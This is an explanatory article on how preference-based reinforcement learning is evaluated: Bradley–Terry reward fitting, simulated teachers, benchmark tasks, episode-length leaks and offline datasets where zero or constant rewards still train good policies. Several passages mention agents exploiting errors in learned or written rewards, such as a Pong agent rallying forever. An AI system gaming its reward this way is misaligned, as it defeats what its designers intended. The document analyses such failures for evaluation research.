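# How preference-based reinforcement learning is evaluated: tasks, label sources and normalised scores

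## Learning from preferences, and how a hidden reward makes it measurable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Somebody has to write the function that computes the reward, and for many tasks that is the hard part. Few people could write a formula for a well-cleaned table, and agents often find ways to score highly on a formula without doing what its author meant. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) replaces the formula with comparisons. A person, or a program standing in for one, picks the better of two short pieces of behaviour, and the agent learns from a few hundred or a few thousand such choices.

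*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. It treats PbRL as one part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a wider term that also covers ratings, corrections and comments in plain language. Researchers often use the two names interchangeably.

### The vocabulary, on a simulated walker

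*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of simulated control tasks that PbRL researchers still use. One features the walker, a flat two-legged figure. Its *state* at each time step is described by 18 numbers, the positions and velocities of its parts. The agent then chooses an *action*, six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. Nowadays it is a neural network, and training adjusts that network.

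At every step the simulator computes a reward between 0 and 1 from how upright the torso is, how high it is and, in the walking version, how fast the figure moves forward. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so its *return*, the sum of its rewards, lies between 0 and 1,000. A *segment* is a short stretch of states and actions cut from an episode. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark made for PbRL, uses 50-step segments of the walker's behaviour, so a segment's return lies between 0 and 50.

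### The loop

A PbRL agent sees the same states and takes the same actions, but the simulator's reward never reaches it. What replaces the reward is a cycle:

1. The agent acts in the simulator and stores what happened. An untrained agent mostly flails, which gives a labeller little to compare, so Lee and colleagues first spend some thousands of steps rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states.
2. A selection rule picks pairs of segments from the store. A common rule trains several copies of the reward network and picks the pairs on which they disagree most.
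3. A labeller compares each pair and gives a preference label: first better, second better, equal, or no answer. The first three become the number pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Pairs without an answer drop out.
4. A neural network learns to assign a reward to each state and action such that the preferred segments come out with the higher totals. This is the learned reward.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the learned reward, and the cycle starts again with the behaviour of the improved policy.

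In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) collected ten rounds of 100 labels on the walker task, with the rounds 20,000 steps apart. The last round came at step 190,000 and training continued to step 500,000, so for well over half the run the agent was optimising a reward that was no longer being corrected with new labels.

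Repeating the loop matters because early labels cover only the situations that an early policy reaches, and the learned reward can be wrong about the rest. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got poor results when they collected all the labels at the start. In the video game Pong, some of their agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

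### From comparisons to a reward

Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for its sum over a segment $\sigma$. The model gives the probability that a labeller prefers segment 1 to segment 2 as

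$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)+\exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2)]\right)}.$$

Only the difference between the two sums counts. Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs, where $(y_1,y_2)$ is the label:

$$L=-\sum \left[\,y_1\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+y_2\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\right].$$

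Suppose the current learned reward adds up to 30 over one walker segment and 28 over another. The difference of 2 gives odds of $e^2\approx 7.4$ to 1 in favour of the first, or a predicted probability of 0.881. If the labeller chooses the first segment, the pair adds $-\ln 0.881\approx 0.13$ to the loss and the network hardly changes. If the labeller chooses the second, the pair adds $-\ln 0.119\approx 2.13$, and the next update moves the two sums closer together, with a gradient about seven times as large as for the first label. A label of "equal" adds 1.13 and also moves the sums closer together, but with a smaller gradient than a label for the second segment.

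Under this formula, one wrong label can produce a very large loss if the network gives the opposite preference a probability close to 1. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. This changes the predicted probability of 0.881 to about 0.843 and caps the loss from any single pair at about 3.

A return of 400 on one method's learned reward cannot be compared with a return of 600 on another's. Adding the same constant to the learned reward at every step raises both segments' sums equally, since the segments have the same length, and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The labels therefore do not determine the reward's zero point, and researchers usually rescale the reward to suit the training algorithm. Even if returns were comparable, they would not be a reliable measure of performance, because an agent that has found an error in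 its learned reward will score very well on it.

The recipe has lasted. *PrefO2O* (2026), published in October 2026, has the same segments, the same Bradley–Terry probabilities and the same loss.

### Online, offline, and without a learned reward

The loop above is *online* PbRL: the agent acts in the environment while it learns, and its own behaviour supplies the segments. In *offline* PbRL, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) uses a strict definition in which the learner has no access to the environment and does not know the true reward. It has only recorded trajectories, which may come from random behaviour or other tasks, and a small number of preference labels on snippets of them. The usual method fits a reward function to the labels, uses it to assign a reward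 to every recorded step, and then runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. This is attractive because it is safer and cheaper than having a robot try out behaviours while people work out what they want from it.

Some methods leave out the learned reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) trains the policy directly on the labels by supervised learning. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) trains a network to estimate the long-run value of each action, and the implied reward can be calculated from those estimates. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) first learns a general description of the environment from unlabelled data, then uses the preferences to search for the task within it. Yang, Hsu and colleagues chose this approach partly because the rewards they fitted with the Bradley–Terry model on two walker tasks bunched towards the middle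 of the range and matched the true ones badly. Evaluators have no separate reward network to examine with these methods, but they can still test the policy in the same way as any other.

### Hiding the reward

People turn to PbRL when they have no reward function, but without one there is no obvious way to tell how well it worked. Researchers therefore mostly test it on tasks that do have a reward function, such as the walker. They withhold the reward from the learner, obtain preference labels, train a policy from the labels, and then use the reward to score the policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the full version, in which the hidden reward is also used to produce the labels. A program adds up the task reward over each segment and reports which total is higher. Such a program is a simulated teacher, and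 one that always picks the higher total is an oracle teacher.

Metcalf and colleagues report that most PbRL development relies on simulated teachers. The reason is that simulated teachers give labels instantly and for free, while human labelling is slow. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 labels take about five hours of human work. In online PbRL, each run needs fresh labels because each agent produces its own segments. At 5,000 labels per run, comparing five methods on seven games with ten runs each would take 350 runs and about 1,750 hours of labelling.

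Researchers still use this practice. Yang and colleagues gave each method 2,000 simulated comparisons and measured the return on the hidden task reward. On the walking task, their own method averaged 961.5, and the best of the five earlier methods averaged 219.6. Because the scale runs to 1,000, these scores also show how close each method came to the maximum.

Christiano and colleagues were the first to use a hidden reward this way on a large scale. They tested their algorithm on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, with 700 human labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. For comparison, they also ran it with labels from an oracle, and ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant, where they did clearly better. On most of the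 games, they did about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse. These comparisons are rough because each human curve comes from a single run, while the others average three or five runs.

They also had to remove other clues to the hidden reward. The robot tasks normally end the episode when the robot falls over, which reveals to the learner that falling is bad, so they made the episodes continue after a fall and added a penalty to the hidden reward instead. The Atari games display the score on the screen, so they blacked it out, along with the speedometer in the racing game Enduro.

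### What the device takes for granted

Scoring by the hidden reward makes sense if the hidden reward is what the labeller wants. With a simulated teacher this is true by construction. With people it depends on the task and the instructions, and even in the 2017 experiments the hidden reward and the labellers' preferences did not quite match. The standard robot rewards penalise large joint forces, which labellers can't see in a video clip, so Christiano and colleagues removed that term. For the Ant, they told labellers to prefer a robot standing upright. Human labels led to a higher score than the simulated teacher's labels on this task, and they credit that instruction, so here the mismatch raised the score.

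A mismatch between the hidden reward and the intended behaviour can also go unnoticed. Metcalf and colleagues asked a crowd to label the walker's walking task, and the resulting policy runs, with both feet off the ground at one point. The task reward has terms for posture, height and forward speed but none for keeping a foot down, so the score does not reflect a difference that someone who wanted a walk would notice.

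A further assumption sits inside the Bradley–Terry model, namely that people judge a segment by the reward collected during it. Knox and colleagues think this is wrong. Take a maze that gives −1 per step until the agent reaches the exit, and two segments of two steps, both starting five steps away. In one the agent walks towards the exit, in the other away from it. Each collects −2, so the model predicts a coin toss, though hardly anyone would hesitate. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to *regret*, the amount by which a segment falls short of the best possible play:

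$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return obtainable from state $s$ (this form is for environments without chance). The first segment has regret $-5-(-2-3)=0$ and the second $-5-(-2-7)=4$. With regret in place of summed reward, the logistic formula gives the first a 98% chance. In a small grid world where they collected human labels, regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did.

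This matters for any evaluation with a simulated teacher that sums rewards, because the teacher's labels follow exactly the rule that most methods assume, and people's labels may not. Basing the teacher's labels on regret instead takes a lot of computation, because it requires knowing the best possible play from every state. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids this calculation in its experiments by comparing whole trajectories, but this makes it harder to learn which moments led to the preference. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and Knox (2025) instead tried to make people's labels fit a given preference model by training labellers to follow it, showing them the quantities behind it, or rewording the question. Each intervention brought labels closer to at least one of the models they tested, which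 suggests that human labels partly depend on how the experimenter asks for them.

### What an evaluator has to decide

Anyone who sets up such an evaluation has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

- Which tasks to use and, for an offline method, which dataset. On many standard offline datasets Shin and colleagues could replace every reward with zero or a constant and still train about as good a policy, so a high score there may owe nothing to the labels.
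- Who gives the labels: an oracle teacher, a simulated teacher with deliberate errors like those in B-Pref, people, or an AI model. If people, what to tell them.
- How many labels each method may use, how much tuning it gets, how many times to repeat each run, and which saved version of the policy counts as the result.
- What to measure. The return on the hidden reward is the usual answer and a success rate the usual alternative. Some evaluators also inspect the learned reward, and for a behaviour with no score, such as the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged robot with 900 comparisons, somebody has to watch the videos.
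- How to put returns from different tasks on one scale, for example by dividing by the return of an agent trained on the task reward, and how to average them afterwards.

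## Choosing simulated tasks for agents that learn by interacting

Researchers usually take tasks for online PbRL from suites made for ordinary reinforcement learning and hide the reward from the agent. The suite's designers have already decided what the agent observes, what the reward is and when an episode ends, and each of these decisions affects what a PbRL score means.

### From Atari and Gym to two newer suites

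Christiano and colleagues took their seven Atari games from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection for testing agents. The agent sees the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and the hidden reward comes from the game's points. Their eight robot tasks came from OpenAI Gym, an older suite, and run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The hidden reward in these tasks depends on distances, positions and velocities. Christiano and colleagues point out that something simpler than a neural network could have fitted each of these eight rewards. Success on the robot tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method can learn a complicated reward.

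Most later work uses the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World. Both also run in MuJoCo, so "MuJoCo tasks" in a paper can mean any of the three.

In the Control Suite, the agent normally receives numbers describing the body. The walker has 24, computed from the 18 that make up its state. All the benchmark tasks have the same reward range as the walker, and some use very short formulas. The cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, earns its forward speed divided by 10 metres per second, capped at 1. At a steady 5 metres per second, it would collect 500 over an episode. The formula does not include posture, so a cheetah sliding on its back at 10 metres per second would earn the maximum reward, though a person labelling clips might judge it differently. Tassa and colleagues also mention running backwards or sideways as possible solutions for their humanoid.

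*DeepMind Control Suite* tested a variety of learning agents on every task before release and put a task in the benchmarking set only if at least one agent solved it. This helps PbRL evaluators rule out an impossible task as the reason for a low score on the benchmarking set. *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the suite, treats any score below 800 as clearly sub-optimal, while a perfect 1,000 is usually out of reach.

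Meta-World has 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or picking up an object and placing it somewhere. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm completes the task. The simulated teacher's labels come from a reward for partial progress, but the score comes from a separate yes-or-no test, so an arm that collects reward by hovering near the goal still fails. On the Control Suite's walker, by contrast, one function produces both the labels and the score.

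McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-World+* that a second set of reward functions replaced Meta-World's original set at some point, amid a number of undocumented changes. In the pick-and-place task, the reward per step at success went from about 1,200 to 10. They trained the same algorithms on both versions. PaCo, which learns many tasks at once, reached a success rate of 26.2% on a set of ten tasks with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new. These agents received the reward directly, but a simulated teacher computes its labels from the same function, so PbRL results may well depend on the version too.

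Returns from Meta-World are hard to interpret even when the version is known. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests PEBBLE, a widely used online PbRL algorithm, on the task Sweep Into. With 10% uniform noise in the labels, it reports a mean return of about 850 and a standard deviation of about 934. Some runs probably went well and others made almost no progress, but readers can't tell from these two numbers how often the arm completed the task.

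Researchers also change what the agent observes. *PAWS* (2026), which learns from recorded Meta-World behaviour, modifies the tasks by varying the goal and the arm's starting position, adding the target to the agent's input, and removing the history of earlier arm states. Adding the target matters most because, if the target moves between episodes and the input omits it, the reward network can receive identical inputs for two segments with opposite labels.

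### B-Pref's four tasks

Lee and colleagues chose two tasks from each suite for B-Pref. Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk come from the Control Suite, which added the quadruped, a four-legged robot, after the 2018 paper. Button Press and Sweep Into come from Meta-World. In Sweep Into, the arm has to sweep a puck into a hole. In all four tasks, the agent receives body-state numbers rather than images, and the reward is *dense*, meaning that it reflects partial progress as well as completion.

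Lee and colleagues left out images and *sparse* rewards, which stay at zero until something rare happens, to isolate preference learning from other problems. With images, the agent also has to learn to find the relevant objects among the pixels. With a sparse reward, it first has to reach the rare event by chance. A failure could then come from poor vision or poor exploration and have little to do with preferences. The choice is sensible, but it leaves a good deal untested, and Lee and colleagues list both omissions among the benchmark's limitations.

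Images are much larger inputs than body states. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) gives both input formats for several Control Suite tasks. For balancing a pole on a cart, the body state is 5 numbers, while a single colour image is 3 × 84 × 84, or 21,168 numbers. The Atari agents of 2017 learned from pixels, so B-Pref is a step back in this respect.

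Sparse rewards cause a problem specific to simulated teachers. In the Control Suite's ball-in-cup task, the reward is 1 while the ball is in the cup and 0 otherwise. Early in training nearly every segment has a return of 0, so the teacher can only answer "equal", even when a person would see that the ball bounced off the rim in one clip and hung limp in the other. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar effect in the racing game Enduro, where an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car. Their human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on these labels beat the same kind of agent trained on the true score.

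*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of very small diagnostic tasks, one of which isolates the exploration problem. The agent gets a reward only if it makes ten correct two-way choices in a row, so random play succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. A preference learner did worse on this task than methods that learn from demonstrations, because it had to reach the goal on its own before that outcome could be labelled as preferred.

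Dense rewards have the opposite effect and make the labels unusually informative. The Meta-World rewards are designed to guide a robot arm through reaching, grasping and moving, and a simulated teacher's labels include that guidance. *SENIOR* (2025), an online method tested on Meta-World, describes this set-up as giving an upper limit on performance. A real application would not have such a reward written in advance.

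B-Pref also has no task without a written reward. Christiano and colleagues tried a few such tasks besides the backflip, including a cheetah running on one leg (800 comparisons) and a car in Enduro that keeps level with the traffic instead of passing it (about 1,300). Lee and colleagues also point out that B-Pref doesn't test whether a learned reward still works when the physics or the starting positions change.

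### How a task can give away its goal

Gym and the Control Suite both have a two-legged walker, but in Gym the episode ends when the robot falls, so an agent can learn part of the task without labels. If an episode can last up to 1,000 steps and the agent gets +1 at every step, whatever it does, it earns more reward by staying upright longer.

| Behaviour | Return if a fall ends the episode | Return if every episode lasts 1,000 steps |
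|---|---|---|
| Falls at step 80 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Stands still | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walks | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the middle column the agent has a strong reason to stay on its feet, though nobody has expressed any preference about falling. In the right-hand column it has no reason to do anything in particular. The +1 is the same for walking and standing, so here the leak reveals only part of the task. A leak can also reveal the whole task, as in MountainCar, a classic exercise in which a car has to reach a hilltop. The episode ends when the car gets there, so a reward of −1 per step is enough to teach the task. According to the documentation for imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, MountainCar and the pole-balancing task CartPole come down to learning one bit, the sign of the reward.

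Ending episodes early is a particular problem for preference learning because the labels don't determine the reward's zero point. When all episodes last 1,000 steps, adding 0.5 to the learned reward at each step raises every return by 500 and leaves their ranking unchanged. If falling ends the episode, the same change adds 40 to the return of a robot that falls at step 80 and 500 to that of a robot that stays up. Two methods could therefore learn equally well from the labels but score differently because one happens to produce higher rewards at every step.

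Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, measured the effect on Hopper, a one-legged Gym robot that earns a bonus for every step it survives. They used GAIL, an imitation method in which a network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent is rewarded for behaviour the network classifies as the expert's. They left the network untrained, so it output 0.5 for every input and the agent received a constant reward of about 0.69 per step. Without demonstrations, the agent reached a return of around 1,000, a third of the expert's, and did better than an agent that had copied the expert's actions directly.

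Freire and colleagues tested only two toy tasks with three states each, though Shin and colleagues credit them with finding that a reward of +1 or −1 everywhere is often enough to imitate a policy on standard benchmarks. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or leave from the second state and end the episode. In the first task, every step gives +1, so staying earns 10 and leaving at the first chance earns 2. In the second, every step gives −1, so leaving at the first chance is best. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the first task and did worse than random play on the second, while a third implementation did the reverse.

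The implementation they tested of Christiano and colleagues' preference-learning method performed like an expert in some runs and like a random policy in others. It compared segments of equal length, and on these tasks all such segments have the same return, so the labels contained no information. The agent kept the reward its network started with, and the run got a perfect score if that reward happened to have the right sign.

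Christiano and colleagues had already removed the leak from their own tasks, both games and robots. A game still restarted after the last life, but the agent received no signal that a life or a game had ended, so it experienced play as one long episode. In all the games but Pong, the simulated teacher's reward included a penalty at that point instead, so the agent could learn that dying is bad only through the labels.

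The Control Suite does not need this fix because its standard tasks have no terminal states. The software also marks the last step as a cut-off rather than a true ending, so an agent should not assign zero value to what would have followed. For other suites, seals, a companion project to the imitation library, provides fixed-length versions of many robot tasks. By default, imitation does not allow a preference learner to train on episodes of varying length. Its developers accept exceptions, such as a task where a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if the robot falls over. That ending reveals very little about the task, so disclosing it is enough.

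### What online papers use now

Meta-World and the Control Suite still dominate. *SENIOR* uses six Meta-World tasks, all with doors, windows or handles. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use four Control Suite tasks and five from Meta-World. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a mostly theoretical paper, uses one task from each suite, the walker and Door Open, and runs PEBBLE with the code that Lee and colleagues released with B-Pref. Ready-made code like this is probably a large part of why the same tasks recur. Reusing tasks also lets researchers compare a new result on the walker, for example, with several years of older ones.

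The set of tasks has widened slightly. *PB²* (2025) uses locomotion tasks from the Control Suite and two navigation tasks in which the agent gets between 4 and 20 comparisons. *SENIOR* includes four tasks on a physical robot. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) uses the walker and a driving task called Highway-fast. Papers also use more Meta-World tasks than B-Pref did, though the additional ones are of the same kind.

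A narrow set of tasks can favour a method without anyone intending it. Muslimani and Taylor record 50,000 steps of random behaviour, label every step with the lowest reward the task can give, and train the reward network on this data before asking for any preferences. They added this step to four algorithms on nine tasks, and it significantly improved results in 23 of the 36 combinations and significantly worsened them in none. The method relies on random behaviour being nearly worthless. That holds for a walker that can't yet stand, and for the cart-and-pole task they chose, where the pole starts hanging down. It would be much less true of the suite's balancing version, where the pole starts almost upright and even a random agent collects reward for a while.

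### Questions to ask of a task

- Can the same reinforcement learning algorithm solve the task in the same number of steps when it sees the true reward? If it can't, a low PbRL score says little about the preference method.
- Does the agent's behaviour affect how long an episode lasts? If so, use a fixed-length version, or train once on +1 per step and once on −1 and publish both scores next to the method's own.
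- Does the agent's input contain everything the reward depends on, such as the position of a moving target? Does it contain anything that gives the reward away, such as a score on the screen?
- How many pairs of segments from an untrained agent have equal returns? A few hundred random pairs are enough for an estimate. If most of them tie, the experiment is largely a test of exploration.
- Do the highest-scoring episodes look right to a person? This matters most when human labels are to follow later.
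- Which version of the suite and of its reward functions is in use, and what has the experimenter changed? For Meta-World, a return without this information can't be compared with anyone else's.
- What does the method assume about the task, and is there at least one task in the set where the assumption fails?

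## Choosing offline datasets and checking that the reward matters

An offline PbRL experiment usually starts from a dataset that somebody else recorded. On many standard datasets, the same training algorithm does about as well when every reward in the data is zero, so a good result there doesn't show that the preference labels helped.

### What D4RL contains

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that most offline PbRL papers test on D4RL, a collection that Fu, Kumar and colleagues released in 2020. Its best-known part covers three of the Gym robots: hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah. Each robot has five datasets, which differ in the policy that controlled it:

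- *random*: an untrained policy;
- *medium*: a policy whose training stopped partway;
- *medium-replay*: everything the agent experienced on its way to the medium level, early failures included;
- *expert*: a fully trained policy;
- *medium-expert*: half medium data and half expert data.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the average score of the recorded episodes, on a scale where 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 that of an expert:

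| Robot | random | medium | medium-replay | medium-expert | expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper | 1.2 | 44.3 | 15.0 | 64.8 | 108.5 |
| walker2d | 0.0 | 62.0 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 107.1 |
| halfcheetah | −0.1 | 40.7 | 27.2 | 64.4 | 88.1 |

D4RL also has mazes, a kitchen with a robot arm, a robot hand and traffic simulations. In the maze2d datasets, a ball rolls through a maze towards one random goal after another, while the task is to reach a single fixed goal. The data therefore contain many examples of moving through the maze but few of doing the task.

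### Testing datasets with zero and constant rewards

Shin and colleagues trained policies on each of 17 D4RL datasets with three rewards: the true reward, zero everywhere, and a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. Their main results use advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an offline algorithm that copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out well. They scored every policy by the true reward, averaged the scores over three runs, and also reported the return of a random policy for comparison.

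To summarise each dataset they calculate a degradation percentage. Write $J_{\text{true}}$ for the return after training on the true reward, and $J_{\text{best}}$ and $J_{\text{worst}}$ for the highest and lowest of the other three returns (zero reward, constant reward, random policy). Then

$$D=\frac{\max(J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{best}},\,0)}{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{worst}}}\times 100\%.$$

On halfcheetah-medium, the true reward led to a return of 4,096.0, the constant to 3,984.4 and zeros to 3,898.3, while the random policy got −285.8. So

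$$D=\frac{4096.0-3984.4}{4096.0+285.8}=\frac{111.6}{4381.8}=2.5\%.$$

On some offline datasets, replacing the reward with a constant barely lowers the return. On maze2d-medium, however, training with the true reward gave a return of 134.6, while the two wrong rewards gave 30.5 and 34.5, both below the 44.8 from moving at random. The gap between the true reward and the best of these alternatives is (134.6 − 44.8)/(134.6 − 30.5) = 86.3% of the gap between the true reward and the worst.

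Shin and colleagues kept the datasets with a degradation above 20%, a cut-off they chose to leave their own method some room for improvement. This excluded 12 of the 17 datasets, including all five hopper datasets, four of which have a degradation of exactly 0. The remaining five were two mazes, a traffic-merging task, halfcheetah-random and kitchen-complete.

The last two are weak choices. On halfcheetah-random, the return was 11.0 with the true reward and −48.3 with zeros, so the cheetah hardly moved in either case. The printed returns also give a degradation of 19.98%, almost exactly at the cut-off. The kitchen figures are too inconsistent to be a sound basis for choosing a dataset. Kitchen-complete and kitchen-partial have identical printed returns (0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.0), but the table gives degradations of 25.0% and 0.0%. Rounding to one decimal could explain that difference, but not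 the result for kitchen-mixed, where the constant reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3. The formula gives 0 for these values, but the table has 16.7%.

### Why a wrong reward can be enough

Part of the explanation is that offline algorithms imitate. AWR chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{R-V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $R$ is the return that followed action $a$ in the recording, $V(s)$ is the return the algorithm expects from state $s$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly good outcomes count. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V(s)$ are both zero and every recorded action gets the weight $e^0=1$. What remains is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the policy to copy the recorded action in each state. When an expert produced the data, the copy is good too, whatever the reward.

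A constant reward also reduces AWR to behaviour cloning if all episodes have the same length. If some end early, a positive constant gives more weight to actions that led to longer episodes. The results fit this explanation, though with three runs each they are only suggestive. The constant did better than zeros on all five hopper datasets (1,192.8 against 963.6 on hopper-medium, for example). On halfcheetah, where every episode runs for 1,000 steps, neither was consistently better.

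Imitation cannot fully explain how offline algorithms score well with the wrong reward. On hopper-medium, the recorded episodes average 44.3 points on D4RL's scale and behaviour cloning reaches 53.3. Li and colleagues trained an algorithm called ATAC on the same data, and it scored 84.8 with the true reward, 94.0 with zero rewards and 91.5 with the true reward multiplied by −1. The policies trained with zero or negated rewards did far better than the behaviour in the data, even though neither reward favoured better behaviour.

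Li and colleagues studied this with about 16,000 agents, using five offline algorithms. ATAC and PSPI have theoretical guarantees of caution, IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners, and the decision transformer is a sequence model that predicts the next action from a target return and the recent past. They ran these on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 from Meta-World, with the true reward and three wrong ones: zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the negated true reward. Each final score averages ten runs, with 50 test episodes per run.

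Their explanation starts from *pessimism*. An offline agent can't test actions for itself. If it overestimates the value of an action missing from the data, no new experience will correct the error, and training will push the policy towards that action. Offline algorithms therefore assign low values to actions that lead away from the data, or keep the policy close to the one that produced the data. As a side effect, they favour policies that stay within the data for a long time. Li and colleagues call this the *survival instinct*.

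They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the given reward under the constraint of staying among the recorded states and actions. If nearly every policy that meets this constraint is good at the task, the reward has little effect on how well the learned policy performs. They call this property of the dataset a *positive data bias*.

A small grid world shows how pessimistic planning differs from behaviour cloning. The agent has to reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings end when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay on it indefinitely. A pessimistic planner treats the end of a recording as a bad outcome, which lowers the value of the steps leading up to it. The planner therefore reaches the key with all three wrong rewards. Behaviour cloning fails because it copies one action at a time, including the actions that led to the lava.

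### Why hopper and walker2d differ from halfcheetah

An episode ends when the hopper or walker falls, so longer recordings tend to have higher returns. Li and colleagues call this *length bias*. It is strongest in hopper-medium, where the score is almost proportional to episode length. The recorded episodes last 457 steps on average, while policies that ATAC trains with any of the three wrong rewards last nearly the full 1,000. In these recordings, a hopper that stays up also hops forward, so a policy that stays within the data also moves forward.

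A halfcheetah can't end its episode by falling. All its recordings last 1,000 steps, whether it runs fast or slowly, so a policy can stay within the data at either speed. On halfcheetah-medium, ATAC scored between 41.4 and 43.1 with wrong rewards, close to the 42.2 of behaviour cloning, and 51.2 with the true reward. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, it scored between 41.0 and 46.4 with wrong rewards and 91.5 with the true reward. Half of that dataset shows mediocre running and half shows expert running, and the algorithm needs the reward to distinguish them.

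Variety in the data has a similar effect for the robots that can fall. Hopper-medium-replay comes from many successive policies, so it contains more ways to stay upright. ATAC scored 101.5 on it with the true reward and between 48.1 and 77.2 with the wrong ones. Expert data are the opposite extreme because they show only one way to behave, and it is a good one. All five algorithms reached expert level on walker2d-expert and halfcheetah-expert with wrong rewards.

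Li and colleagues also propose a number for the positive bias of a dataset. With $\hat J^*$ for an estimate of the best possible return,

$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}}.$$

These estimates treat 100 as the best possible score. On hopper-medium, ATAC's lowest score with a wrong reward was 91.5, so the estimate is 100/(100 − 91.5) = 11.8. On halfcheetah-medium, the lowest was 41.4, so the estimate is 100/(100 − 41.4) = 1.7. If the worst of the three rewards leads to a score of 0, the estimate is 1. On hopper-expert, even the lowest score was above 100, so the denominator is 0 and the estimate is infinite.

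The estimated bias should not be the only test, because it leaves out the score with the true reward. On hopper-random, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6, 18.4 and 30.5 with the three wrong ones, so a PbRL method that recovered the true reward perfectly would look worse than one that learned nothing. Yet the lowest wrong-reward score, 18.4, gives an estimated bias of only 1.2, which makes the dataset look safe. The degradation percentage reveals the problem, since it is 0 whenever a wrong reward does better than the true one.

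### The same dataset under different algorithms

Shin and colleagues repeated their test with three more offline algorithms: BCQ, BEAR and CQL. For these they divided the loss by the absolute value of $J_{\text{true}}$, which causes trouble when that return is close to zero. With BCQ on halfcheetah-random, the true reward led to −0.6 and the constant to −1.5, a negligible difference that comes out as a degradation of 133.9%. Applying the formula from their main table to all four algorithms gives figures that can be compared:

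| Degradation (%) | AWR | BCQ | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 2.5 | 12.1 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 4.6 | 5.8 | 13.5 | 72.9 |
| halfcheetah-random | 20.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 96.3 |
| hopper-random | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 47.7 |
| maze2d-medium | 86.3 | 74.2 | 0.0 | 71.5 |

Halfcheetah-medium is the only dataset on which all four algorithms lead to the same conclusion. On halfcheetah-random, CQL reached a return of 3,140.7 with the true reward, while the other three stayed between −0.6 and 11.0. CQL could use the reward, so its return could fall when the reward was wrong. BEAR's degradation in the maze was 0.0 because it failed at the task altogether. Its return with the true reward was 18.6, below the random policy's 44.8. Low degradation can mean either that the data are good enough to do without the reward or that the algorithm can't use it, and the two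 cases can be distinguished only by looking at the returns.

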